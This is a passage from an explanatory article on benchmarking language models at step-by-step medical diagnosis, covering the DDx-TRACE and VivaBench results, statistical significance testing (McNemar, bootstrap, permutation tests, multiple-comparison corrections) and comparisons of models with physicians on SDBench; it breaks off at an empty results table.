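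A replay can also give each model the other's findings. If Model D diagnoses better from Model E's findings than from its own, its weakness is in choosing tests. If Model E does no better with Model D's findings, its weakness is more likely in interpretation. Each model makes one extra diagnosis per case and requests no new tests.

All six models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

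### DDx-TRACE

VivaBench describes scans in words, so a radiologist has already done part of the interpretation. *DDx-TRACE* (May 2026) gives the model the images. Its 211 brain, spine and nerve cases come from EuroRad, a European collection of radiology teaching cases. The researchers scored 191 of them, excluding 20 whose labels even the senior physicians could not settle.

The model starts with the patient's history but no list of the available studies. At each turn it requests one imaging study in its own words, receives the matching images if the case has any, and lists four possible diagnoses with probabilities. When it stops, it must also give the lesion's location. A judge scores the leading diagnosis from 0 to 1, with partial credit, so the averages below are not percentages of cases solved.

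The researchers tested 13 models in the standard process, then ran five of them under controlled conditions. Here are the average diagnosis scores for all five, with three of the models shown separately:

| Condition | Average | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Standard process | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| All images at once | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
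| Studies in random order | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Studies in the physicians' preferred order | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Standard process, with experts' written findings added to the images | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Giving the models every image raised average accuracy by 0.03, and showing the studies in the physicians' preferred order raised it by 0.05. Adding written findings to the images that the models had requested raised it by 0.19. In this benchmark, most of the recoverable accuracy was lost in reading images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the extreme case, gaining 0.04 from seeing all the images and 0.27 from the written findings.

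The order of the studies made almost no difference (0.43 against 0.44). Both conditions that presented the studies one at a time scored slightly above the one that presented all the images at once. A typical case contained only four studies, so this is weak evidence about long workups.

The models also requested more of the studies that physicians had labelled essential when the images came with written findings (73%, compared with 64% in the standard process). A model that misses a lesion on the first scan has no reason to order the scan that would characterise it. Poor image interpretation therefore caused some of the apparent errors in test choice in the standard process.

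The share of the possible gain that the models captured depends heavily on which run sets the ceiling. With all the images as the ceiling, the five models captured (0.39 − 0.26) / (0.42 − 0.26), or about 81%. With the written findings as the ceiling, they captured 0.13 of 0.32, or about 41%. The 81% describes models that have to read the images themselves, and the 41% describes models with an expert reading for them. For MedGemma 27B, the image-based ratio is undefined because the model scored 0.14 both with no images and with all of them.

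The run with written findings isn't a ceiling, because the models still had to choose the studies. No run gave them every study together with its written findings. Such a run would show how much test choice matters when the models don't have to read images, and the effect could well be larger than 0.03. Experts' descriptions may also contain part of the diagnosis, as a biopsy report does.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the five models in the controlled runs. This could affect its rank among the models, but it matters less for comparisons between conditions, since the same judge scored every condition.

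### Scoring each stage with set questions

Some researchers test each ability with its own question instead of simulating a clinician. Rao and colleagues did this with 21 models and 29 vignettes, or short written cases, in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. Each vignette unfolds in stages, and the models answered set questions about the differential diagnosis, the choice of tests and the final diagnosis. The study found that models were better at the final diagnosis than at the differential. M3 Global Research, a market-research company, adds in its summary that models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible.

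This design makes it easy to see which stage is weak. But with 29 vignettes, each case counts for more than 3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

In this study, the next stage of the vignette appeared whatever tests a model had proposed, so a bad choice lost it marks only on that question. In a full process, a model that leaves bowel cancer off the woman's differential probably won't order a colonoscopy, and it then has to diagnose her without the decisive result. High accuracy on the final question is therefore closer to a full-information score than to a full-process score. This fits the VivaBench results, where the same models looked competent when given the findings but much weaker when they had to obtain them.

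### Stopping too soon

Premature stopping falls between test choice and reasoning, because the model fails to order a test as a result of believing that it already has the answer. In VivaBench, a language model sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable hypothesis, such as pursuing heart failure in a baby who was feeding poorly | 348 |
| Premature closure | 291 |
| Inadequate tests | 90 |
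| Wrong diagnostic code | 9 |

Premature closure accounts for about 39% of these failures. The first three causes are hard to tell apart, so the counts are approximate.

One printed case closely resembles the invented woman's. A 28-year-old man had sudden, severe pain in the upper abdomen. The model gave pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, a confidence of 0.7 and a peptic ulcer 0.2. Two blood tests strongly supported pancreatitis. The model raised its confidence to 1.0 and stopped without ordering an ultrasound, which it had earlier written was indicated. The reference diagnosis was pancreatitis caused by an ulcer that had narrowed the gut and blocked the outlet of the pancreas. Like "iron-deficiency anaemia", the model's answer was correct but left out the cause.

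In another case, the model ordered the wrong test and then relied too heavily on the result. A 63-year-old man had a drooping face and numbness that came and went. The model again assigned a confidence of 0.7, this time to a stroke in the brainstem. It identified an MRI as the ideal test but ordered a CT scan, which finds only about 41% of strokes in that part of the brain. The scan showed no new stroke, and the model diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage that leaves no lasting damage, when the man had in fact had a stroke.

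By Bayes' rule, the clear CT scan should have lowered the probability of a stroke only from 70% to about 58%, if the 0.7 is treated as a probability and CT never reports a stroke that isn't there. Of 100 such patients, 70 have had a stroke, and the scan misses 59% of them, or about 41. The other 30 all have clear scans, so about 41 of the 71 patients with clear scans have had a stroke. An evaluator looking only at the final answer would see a wrong diagnosis, but the transcript contains two mistakes, one in choosing the test and one in interpreting it. Neither would have appeared in a full-information run if the file included the MRI.

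The limits on requests don't explain such early stops, because VivaBench allowed three orders for laboratory tests and three for scans, and the models averaged 1.5 to 3.5 orders in total.

Requesting more studies doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. In *DDx-TRACE*, MedGemma 27B made the most requests, 4.7 per case, but its diagnosis score was 0.17. More than half of its requests matched nothing in the file, though some of those may have been reasonable studies that the original doctors never did. Gemini 3 Flash requested 3.7 studies per case, obtained 77% of the essential ones, and scored 0.54. GPT-5.4 Mini requested 1.5, obtained 43% of the essential ones, and scored 0.35.

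A model can also stop testing too soon and still be right. GPT-5.4 Mini correctly diagnosed caudal regression syndrome, in which the lower spine doesn't form properly, without obtaining the MRI studies that physicians considered relevant. Accuracy counts such a case as fully correct. *DDx-TRACE* therefore also counts the cases in which a model reached a sufficiently correct diagnosis and had obtained every essential study. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on this measure, at 30.9%, and most models scored below 10%. The standard is demanding, and it depends on importance labels that physicians disagreed about. Before senior colleagues settled the differences, two physicians gave a study the same label 75% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.36.

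Evaluators can measure premature stopping directly by recording the model's diagnosis, then requiring three more test requests and a second diagnosis. If the second diagnoses are clearly more accurate, the model was stopping too soon. Evaluators need to include every case, even those the model got right, because being asked to continue may suggest that its first answer was wrong. Suppose that on 100 cases the extra requests turn 12 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 7 percentage points, but the 5 newly wrong answers are evidence of a separate weakness, a readiness to abandon a correct diagnosis.

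## Testing whether differences are significant, within and across benchmarks

A model that gets 80% of one set of cases right might get 74% or 85% of another set that is just as hard, because the two sets happen to contain different numbers of cases it can solve. One model's lead over another can also come from chance. Before trying to explain why one model is better, evaluators need to know how large a lead chance alone could produce.

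### How precise a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar cases. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole collection. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases)

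A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If evaluators drew many new sets of cases and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

| Accuracy | Cases | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 (SDBench's hidden cases) | ±10.5 |
| 80% | 304 (all of SDBench) | ±4.5 |
| 38.4% | 344 (conference cases) | ±5.1 |
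| 63.46% | 1,500 (hospital cases) | ±2.4 |
| 36.23% | 22,901 (rare diseases) | ±0.6 |

The last three rows are DxDirector-7B's scores. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many cases, so a benchmark of a few hundred cases can't distinguish models whose scores differ by 2 points unless the models fail on nearly the same patients.

The interval accounts only for random sampling of cases, not for mistakes by the judge. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Qiu and colleagues' hit ratio covers 3,735 choices of the next test, but they come from only 750 patients, and a model that misunderstands a patient will probably choose badly at several points in the same record. The interval for DiagAgent's 68.49% would be ±1.5 points if the choices were independent and ±3.3 points if all the choices for one patient succeeded or failed together, so the right figure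 lies between the two.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar results within a group are. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

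### Finding an interval by resampling

The bootstrap is a way of calculating an interval without a formula. It treats the cases at hand as a stand-in for the larger collection and draws new sets from them. For DxDirector-7B's 132 right answers on the 344 conference cases, it works like this:

1. Write each result on a slip of paper, giving 132 slips marked "right" and 212 marked "wrong".
2. Draw 344 slips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases will come up two or three times and others not at all.
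3. Calculate the accuracy of this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains runs from about 33% to 44%.

The formula gives the same interval, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many cases. The bootstrap is more useful for figures without a simple formula, such as the share of the possible gain or the cost per additional correct diagnosis. When the figure compares two models, each resample has to contain the same cases for both, as in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), because drawing separately for each model would ignore that both were tested on the same patients.

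Xu and colleagues used 1,000 resamples for most of their intervals but only 200 for the conference cases. With 200 resamples, a 95% interval leaves out just five values at each end, so each endpoint depends on a handful of unusual resamples. Repeating the procedure would typically move each endpoint by about half a point, compared with about 0.2 points for 1,000 resamples. This is a small flaw in an interval 10 points wide, but it is easy to avoid, because resampling reuses existing results and 10,000 resamples take only a few seconds to compute.

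### McNemar's test

On the conference cases, DxDirector-7B's interval runs from 33.3% to 43.5% and GPT-4o's from 25.9% to 35.7%. These intervals overlap, but the models may still differ. Both true values would lie in the overlap only if one model had been lucky and the other unlucky, so the overlap is poor evidence that there is no difference. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for software-testing code, uses this criterion to distinguish top models, though it also uses McNemar's test.

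Separate intervals also don't account for both models being tested on the same cases. A case that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant cases, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each discordant case is equally likely to favor either one.

Suppose two models have nine discordant cases, and model A wins eight of them. If the models were equally good, each case would be like a coin toss, and nine tosses can fall in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Ten of those give model A at least eight wins, and another ten give model B at least eight. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, is therefore 20 / 512, or about 0.04. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Even a five-to-zero split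 gives 0.06, so two models with fewer than six discordant cases can't differ significantly, whatever the size of the benchmark.

For larger numbers there is a shortcut. If one model wins b discordant cases and the other wins c, calculate

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

#### The lead over GPT-4o

On 344 cases, accuracies of 38.4% and 30.8% are about 132 and 106 right answers. Those totals fix DxDirector-7B's lead at 26 cases, but they fit many different splits:

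| Both right | Only DxDirector-7B right | Only GPT-4o right | Both wrong | p-value | 95% interval for the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 46 | 20 | 192 | 0.001 | 3.0 to 12.1 |
| 36 | 96 | 70 | 142 | 0.04 | 0.3 to 14.9 |
| 0 | 132 | 106 | 106 | 0.09 | −1.2 to 16.3 |

The same two published accuracies can therefore give a very convincing, borderline or non-significant result. The bottom row is unlikely because it requires that the models never solved the same case. If their successes were independent, they would share about 41 right answers and the p-value would be about 0.04. Models usually agree somewhat on which cases are easy, so the true p-value is probably lower. Xu and colleagues ran McNemar's test and marked significance levels on their charts. Printing the two discordant counts (the number of cases each model solved that the other missed) would let readers check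 the test.

Whether the borderline row is significant also depends on the version of the test. Many programs apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. With this correction, 96 against 70 gives a p-value of 0.052 instead of 0.04. The exact version, which counts coin tosses as in the nine-case example, gives nearly the same result as the corrected formula. Software packages switch from the exact version to the formula at different points. *evalci* (2026) switches at 25 discordant cases, while *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) recommends the exact version only for samples below 10. Computers can run the exact test on thousands of cases, so evaluators may as well use it throughout.

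#### When published accuracies are enough

A reader can sometimes show that a difference is significant without the discordant counts by assuming the worst case, in which the two models' right answers overlap as little as possible. DxDirector-7B solved about 8,297 of the rare-disease cases and o3-mini about 7,548. Even if they never solved the same case, the shortcut gives 749² / 15,845, or about 35, and the p-value is far below 0.001. The same calculation against DeepSeek-V3 on the hospital cases gives about 47, so chance in the choice of cases is very unlikely to explain either lead.

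The worst case can also reveal that a significance test was run on different numbers from the published scores. Yao and colleagues compared Llama 3's scan orders with clinicians' orders for 117 patients. Llama 3's accuracy was 61.5% and the clinicians' was 39.3%, a gap equal to 26 patients, and their McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.099. But a lead of 26 would give a p-value of at most about 0.02, even if all 117 cases were discordant. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit when some of the ordered scans are appropriate, while McNemar's test needs a yes or no for each patient. The researchers must therefore have tested a yes-or-no version of the score with a smaller gap. Evaluators who convert a graded score to yes or no should publish the conversion rule and the resulting totals.

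#### Differences that are not significant

A benchmark may be too small to detect a real difference. If two models disagree on 20% of cases, evaluators need about 620 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points. For the same chance with 304 cases, the lead has to be about 7 points, and with 56 cases, about 16.

On SDBench's 304 cases, unconstrained MAI-DxO solved about 10 more than o3 alone, a gain that Nori and colleagues didn't find significant. If MAI-DxO solved 25 cases that o3 missed, and o3 solved 15 that MAI-DxO missed, the interval for MAI-DxO's lead would run from about −1 to +7 points, so its panel of simulated doctors might add nothing or a lot. To show that two systems are equally accurate, evaluators have to choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting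 Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its margins in advance for this reason.

### Request counts, useful shares and costs

McNemar's test doesn't suit measures that can take many values, such as the number of requests, the share of requests that were useful, or the price of a workup. Xu and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test for the first two and for the 0-to-10 scores on the hospital patients. This test ranks the values from both models together and checks whether one model's values tend to rank higher.

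The Mann-Whitney test assumes that the two sets of values come from independent samples, such as two separate groups of patients. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same patients. Here is a small invented example of what that assumption can cost:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests by model A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Requests by model B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

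Model A made one fewer request than the other model for every patient. The Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.70 because this difference, though consistent, is small compared with the differences between patients. A test that compares the models patient by patient gives 0.03.

The same patients probably tend to need long workups from both models, and the Mann-Whitney test ignores this pairing, which makes real differences harder to detect. Xu and colleagues' significant results for request counts would therefore probably remain significant in a paired test, but any non-significant result would need checking again.

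#### Two paired tests on one small dataset

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test and the paired permutation test both start from the difference between the models on each case, but they can disagree sharply. Suppose model A makes fewer requests than model B for 11 of 12 patients, by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11, but gets stuck on the last patient and makes 40 more.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and ignores their exact values, so the difference of 40 gets rank 12, only one place above the difference of 11. The ranks in model A's favour add up to 66 and those against it to 12. If the models were equal, each rank would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.03.

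The permutation test uses the actual numbers. If the models are equal, swapping their names on any patient should make no difference, so the test computes the average gap for all 2¹² = 4,096 possible swaps and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. Model A's average is 2.2 requests lower. About 74% of the swaps give a gap at least that large, because the result depends mostly on which side the 40 falls on, so the p-value is 0.74.

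Both results are correct because the two tests compare different things. Model A makes fewer requests for most patients, but there is no good evidence that it makes fewer on average. An evaluator who publishes average counts or costs should use the permutation test, since it tests those averages. The Wilcoxon test suits a claim about the typical patient. If the two tests disagree unexpectedly, that is a good reason to read the transcripts of the longest workups.

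With more than a dozen or so cases, a permutation test has too many possible swaps of paired results to try them all, so programs sample them at random. Nori and colleagues used 10,000 random swaps to test whether MAI-DxO improved the accuracy of each underlying model. The gain averaged 11 points across models and was significant (p < 0.005) for all of them except o3 and o4-mini, whose costs fell significantly instead. The version that combines several panels solved about 21 more cases than o3 alone, a significant gain in accuracy. For right-or-wrong results, the permutation test is the same as the exact McNemar test, because swapping two identical results changes nothing.

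The researchers used a one-sided test, which counted only chance results in MAI-DxO's favour. This halves the p-value, and it is fair only if they had decided beforehand to look for an improvement. The choice matters little here, since a p-value below 0.005 would still be below 0.01 in a two-sided test. It would matter for a one-sided p-value of 0.04, which would become 0.08 in a two-sided test and miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

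### Running each case more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same case because it picks its words partly at random. In a full-process evaluation, one different question early in the case can change every later request, and the simulated clinician and the judge may vary too. A score from one run therefore depends partly on chance, both in the choice of cases and in the run itself.

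Repeating the evaluation reduces only the uncertainty that comes from results varying between runs. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of getting a case right is spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each case twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the cases, and only more cases can reduce it.

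Evaluators should average each case's results over the runs and then compare the models case by case. McNemar's test can't handle averages such as 3 right out of 5, but the permutation test can. Counting every run as a new case overstates precision. Five runs of SDBench would count as 1,520 cases, and an accuracy of 80% would appear to have a margin of error of ±2 points. If Miller's example applied, the true margin would be about ±3 points.

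Yao and colleagues' study has the opposite problem, because its test accounts only for random variation between runs. They set their models to the least random setting, ran each experiment five times and compared the scores of two methods using a t-test, which weighs the gap between two averages against the spread of the scores. Five nearly identical runs have almost no spread, so the p-values were as low as 10⁻¹⁵. Such a value means that the gap would reappear if someone repeated the experiment on the same cases, but it doesn't show whether the gap would appear with new patients.

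The main finding holds because the improvement from looking up guidelines was far too large to be luck. But a t-test on repeated runs would be badly misleading when two models have similar scores. Suppose one model solves 89 of 145 cases and another solves 87, and these scores barely change from run to run. A t-test on five runs of each could easily give a p-value below 0.001. If the first model solved 12 cases that the second missed, and the second solved 10 that the first missed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.83.

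Xu and colleagues also switched off random sampling so that others could reproduce the outputs. Miller advises against switching it off to reduce noise, because that can change the average score. In one of his examples, a model answering true-or-false questions would average 67% with normal sampling and 75% without it. Evaluators should use a model's normal settings if its users will.

A simple way to check the whole procedure is to run one model twice and apply the chosen test as if the two runs came from different models. The test should report a significant difference only about one time in twenty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, which can reveal mistakes in the analysis that a comparison of two different models would hide.

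### Many comparisons in one study

When there is no real difference, a test with a significance threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across 12 such independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

Xu and colleagues ran at least 66 significance tests. They compared DxDirector-7B's accuracy with that of the three strongest competitors on four public sets (12 tests). On three of those sets, they also compared the number of requests and the share that were useful (18 tests). On the hospital patients, they compared it with four commercial models in each of nine departments (36 tests). If none of these differences were real, we would still expect about three to be significant at 0.05. Nearly all of DxDirector-7B's leads point the same way and many are large, so false positives can't explain the general pattern, though they could explain a few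 narrow leads.

#### Testing only the strongest competitors

Leaving out the seven weaker models reduces the number of significance tests, and it is reasonable if the claim is that DxDirector-7B beats the best available models. But it doesn't show how DxDirector-7B compares with a particular model on every benchmark. GPT-4o scored 24.07% on the rare diseases, behind o3-mini, o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3, so the researchers didn't test the difference between it and DxDirector-7B there. Anyone choosing between the two would have to run that test themselves.

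A larger lead isn't always more significant. Suppose that on 344 cases a model leads one rival by 26 cases, with 66 discordant (p ≈ 0.001), and a weaker rival by 30, with 250 discordant (p ≈ 0.06). Evaluators who want to claim that a model beats every competitor should test its lead over each one.

#### Departments and other subgroups

The 1,500 hospital cases cover 17 departments, or about 88 cases each on average. At 60% accuracy, 88 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points, so the ranking within any one department is much less certain than the overall result. The largest lead among the 17 departments is also likely to be partly luck, because choosing the largest favors departments where chance helped the model. The 40-point lead in neurosurgery would probably shrink on new patients, though it may well remain large.

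On the rare diseases, DxDirector-7B came first in 16 of 19 departments. It trailed DeepSeek-V3 by 5.56 points in urology and 7.14 in nephrology, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it may lack knowledge of rare diseases in these related fields. But 5.56% is 1/18 and 7.14% is 1/14, so if those departments had only 18 and 14 cases, the gap was one case in each. Larger departments could produce the same percentages, and reporting the number of cases next to each score would show whether they did.

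Evaluators who care about particular departments should name them before running the models and correct for the number of significance tests. If they find that a model leads in some department only by searching through all the departments afterwards, that is a reason to collect more cases from that department.

### Claims across several benchmarks

Researchers often test two models on several benchmarks and count how many of the differences are significant. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) shows that this count is unreliable because the chance of at least one false positive grows with each benchmark added. The right analysis depends on what the researchers want to claim.

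#### Better on every benchmark

To claim that a model is better on every benchmark, evaluators test each benchmark separately and need a p-value below 0.05 on all of them. They don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a false positive on one benchmark isn't enough to support the claim.

DxDirector-7B's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is statistically significant on all three diagnosis sets, even if the models' correct answers overlapped as little as possible. The evidence is weakest on the conference cases, where DxDirector-7B solved about 132 and DeepSeek-V3 about 100, which gives a p-value of at most about 0.04. The published accuracies don't settle whether DxDirector-7B's lead over GPT-4o is also significant on all three sets, because the p-value on the conference cases could be as high as 0.09.

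Requiring every significance test to pass is strict, because the claim can fail if just one benchmark has too few cases to detect a real lead.

#### Better on at least one benchmark

If evaluators want to announce a win wherever they find one, they must correct for the number of tests. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which *C2-Faith* (2026) explains for readers without statistical training: divide 0.05 by the number of tests and use the result as the threshold. The Holm correction gives the same protection and rejects fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold at each step. For p-values of 0.004, 0.030 and 0.040, it works like this:

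| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | Not significant, so the procedure stops |
| 0.040 | – | Not significant |

Only one of the three results remains significant after correction. Yet all three uncorrected p-values are below 0.05, so they would also support the claim that the model is better on every benchmark. The two claims carry different risks of a false positive. Evaluators who will announce a win on any benchmark have three chances to be misled by luck, while those who will make a claim only if all three tests succeed have one. Evaluators therefore need to choose the claim before seeing the results.

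Dror and colleagues describe an intermediate claim, that a model is better on at least a given number of benchmarks, without saying which. With the same three p-values, that number is only one under a method that assumes nothing about how the benchmarks are related, but three under a method that assumes they are independent. SDBench probably shares many patients with the conference cases in the DxDirector-7B study, so anyone combining those two benchmarks should use the first method.

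#### Better on average

A model's average lead across benchmarks is easy to understand, but it depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. Rare-disease cases make up 93% of the three diagnosis sets in the DxDirector-7B study, so a score pooled over all the cases mostly reflects performance on rare diseases.

| Cases | DxDirector-7B's lead over DeepSeek-V3, in points |
|---|---|
| Conference | 9.2 |
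| Rare diseases | 9.2 |
| Hospital | 16.8 |
| All cases pooled | 9.7 |
| Average of the three, with equal weights | 11.7 |

The equal-weight average gives hospital medicine a third of the weight instead of 6%, which seems fairer for a claim about diagnosis in general. It is less precise, because the 344 conference cases count as much as the 22,901 rare-disease cases. The pooled lead is precise to about ±0.8 points and the equal-weight lead to about ±2.6. These intervals ignore the pairing, and accounting for it would narrow both.

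A mixed model is more flexible. It is a regression, a formula fitted to all the individual results at once, with separate terms for the difficulty of each case, the benchmark it comes from and the model that diagnosed it. The last term estimates one model's average lead over another after allowing for case difficulty and benchmark. Yao and colleagues used a related regression to test whether advice from a language model helped 30 medical students and doctors order the right scan. With the advice, accuracy rose 9.2 points, from 15.8% to 25.0%. After allowing for question difficulty and differences between participants, the estimated gain was 8.1 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 14.0.

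A mixed model can also estimate how much the lead varies between benchmarks, and therefore what lead to expect on a new one. With only three benchmarks, that estimate is based on very little data. An equal-weight average, reported alongside the separate results, is more transparent.

#### Treating each benchmark as one observation

Some researchers apply the signed-rank test to benchmarks instead of cases, using one difference per benchmark. Dror and colleagues trace this practice to Demšar's 2006 work on comparing learning algorithms. Each benchmark counts as one observation, however many cases it has, but the test needs enough benchmarks to detect a difference.

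DxDirector-7B had the highest accuracy on all four public sets, but a sign test across four benchmarks cannot show a significant difference between two models at the 0.05 level. The signs of the differences can fall in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and one model wins on every benchmark in only two of them. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, however large the leads are, so a nonsignificant result from four benchmarks is uninformative. The minimum is 0.063 with five benchmarks and 0.031 with six.

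### A reporting checklist

A published comparison should let a reader repeat every test. It should include:

1. The number of cases and a 95% interval for each accuracy.
2. For each pair of models, the four counts: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong.
3. The size of the lead with its own interval, next to the p-value. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) does this for its visual-reasoning model, reporting a lead of 2.3 points, an interval from 0.7 to 3.9 and a p-value of 0.0265.
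4. The name of each test, whether it paired the cases, and whether it was one-sided or two-sided.
5. The number of resamples or random swaps, which should be at least several thousand.
6. The number of runs per case, the sampling settings, and how the evaluators combined the runs.
7. Any groups of related cases, such as several from one patient, and how the analysis allowed for them. The same applies to repeated diagnoses by the same physicians.
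8. Every comparison the evaluators made, including those they left out of the charts, and the correction they applied.
9. The number of cases in each department or other subgroup, and whether the evaluators chose the subgroups in advance.
10. For several benchmarks, the exact claim, the separate results, and the weights behind any average.
11. A file with each model's result on each case. With it, readers can run any test that the evaluators left out.

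## Comparing models with physicians

A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how physicians would do on the same cases, so researchers ask physicians to take the evaluation too. They often present the gap between the two scores as the main result. Differences in what physicians and models can look up, how long they take and how they write their answers can easily distort this gap.

### What a fair comparison needs

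Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would diagnose the invented woman with bowel cancer better than a family doctor. A fair comparison has to meet five conditions:

1. **The same cases.** If the doctors take 56 cases and the model takes 304, the two scores may differ because one set is harder.
2. **The same opening and simulated clinician.** A doctor who receives the woman's whole file has an easier task than a model that has to request her ferritin.
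3. **Comparable resources.** A model has learned from medical textbooks, so a doctor without any books is at a disadvantage that doesn't exist at work.
4. **The same answer format and judge.** Both sides should give one final diagnosis in similar wording.
5. **Suitable physicians.** They should be the kind of doctor who would see such patients.

Even when a model and a physician use the same interface, it can suit one better than the other. Language models normally work through text, but a physician using a text chat cannot see that a patient looks pale.

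*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* meets the fifth condition but not the fourth. Seven models and 30 gastroenterologists diagnosed patients with digestive symptoms from 67 detailed case reports. The 22 gastroenterologists in the final analysis had a median of 18.5 years of experience. However, the models listed an average of 4.4 to 5.6 possible diagnoses per case and the physicians listed 1.4, so any score that credits a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list favours the models. Each model was also prompted for its single most likely diagnosis, which is better to compare with a physician's first choice.

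The researchers excluded the other eight gastroenterologists because they had answered fewer than 40% of the questions. A minimum like this is necessary, but it can make the remaining group look better than a typical specialist if the doctors who gave up were the ones who found the cases hardest. Evaluators should publish the excluded doctors' scores on the cases they completed.

### Early comparisons

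Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, built 2,400 cases from MIMIC records of patients with four common abdominal conditions, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. When given all the findings for a sample of these cases, physicians diagnosed 89% correctly and the best of the open models tested diagnosed 73%. The models did worse when they had to request the findings themselves, and they often failed to order the examinations and tests that guidelines call for.

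The 89% and 73% are full-information scores, so they compare how well physicians and models interpret findings. They don't show whether the physicians would also have ordered better tests. The models were open models from 2023 built on Llama 2, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

A physician baseline can also include too few physicians to be useful. Schmidgall and colleagues reported that three physicians averaged 54% on AgentClinic, plus or minus 28.5 points. That range, about 26% to 83%, is too wide to tell whether GPT-4, at 52%, was better or worse than a physician.

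### The 21 physicians who took SDBench

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and the UK, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years of experience. Each physician started from the same summary as the models and used a chat window to question the Gatekeeper, order tests and submit a diagnosis. They could take as long as they wanted, and they didn't learn which of their diagnoses were right. The researchers shuffled the order of the cases for each physician so that tiredness would not always affect the same cases.

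| Measure | Physicians' average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.9% |
| Cost per case | $2,963 |
| Questions per case | 6.6 |
| Tests per case | 7.2 |
| Time per case | 11.8 minutes |

The best physician got 41% of cases right, and GPT-4o did better at a lower cost. These figures are weak evidence of how physicians perform in everyday work, because the conference cases are far harder than the ones they normally see. Xu and colleagues put the misdiagnosis rate in ordinary practice at close to 20%, while the SDBench physicians were wrong about 80% of the time.

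On average, the physicians' workups cost about 24% more than budgeted MAI-DxO's ($2,397) and much less than those of o3 alone ($7,850). But four out of five of the physicians' diagnoses were wrong, and many of the misdiagnosed patients would have needed more tests afterwards.

#### Different sets of cases

The physicians took only the 56 newest cases, while the headline scores for the models, including the 80% for MAI-DxO, came from all 304. This breaks the first condition for a fair comparison, but it probably didn't inflate the models' lead, because Nori and colleagues found that the models tended to do better on the 56 cases than on the full set.

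#### No search engines

The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because physicians could have found the published cases and their answers online, and some search engines show AI-written summaries. The rule also fits the aim of measuring what physicians know and can work out unaided.

Barring physicians from outside help doesn't fit the aim of predicting how they would do at work, where they can open a guideline or ask a colleague. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and call their physician results a first-order approximation.

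The physicians may also have hurried. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, and 11.8 minutes is short for a case that fills several journal pages. Giving a few physicians a small number of cases and an hour for each would show how much the pace hurt their performance.

### The *Science* results

The October 2026 version of the study addressed the question of resources by letting physicians use reference materials, which Reuters describes as textbooks and the internet. The scores appear in Yildirim (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*:

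| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
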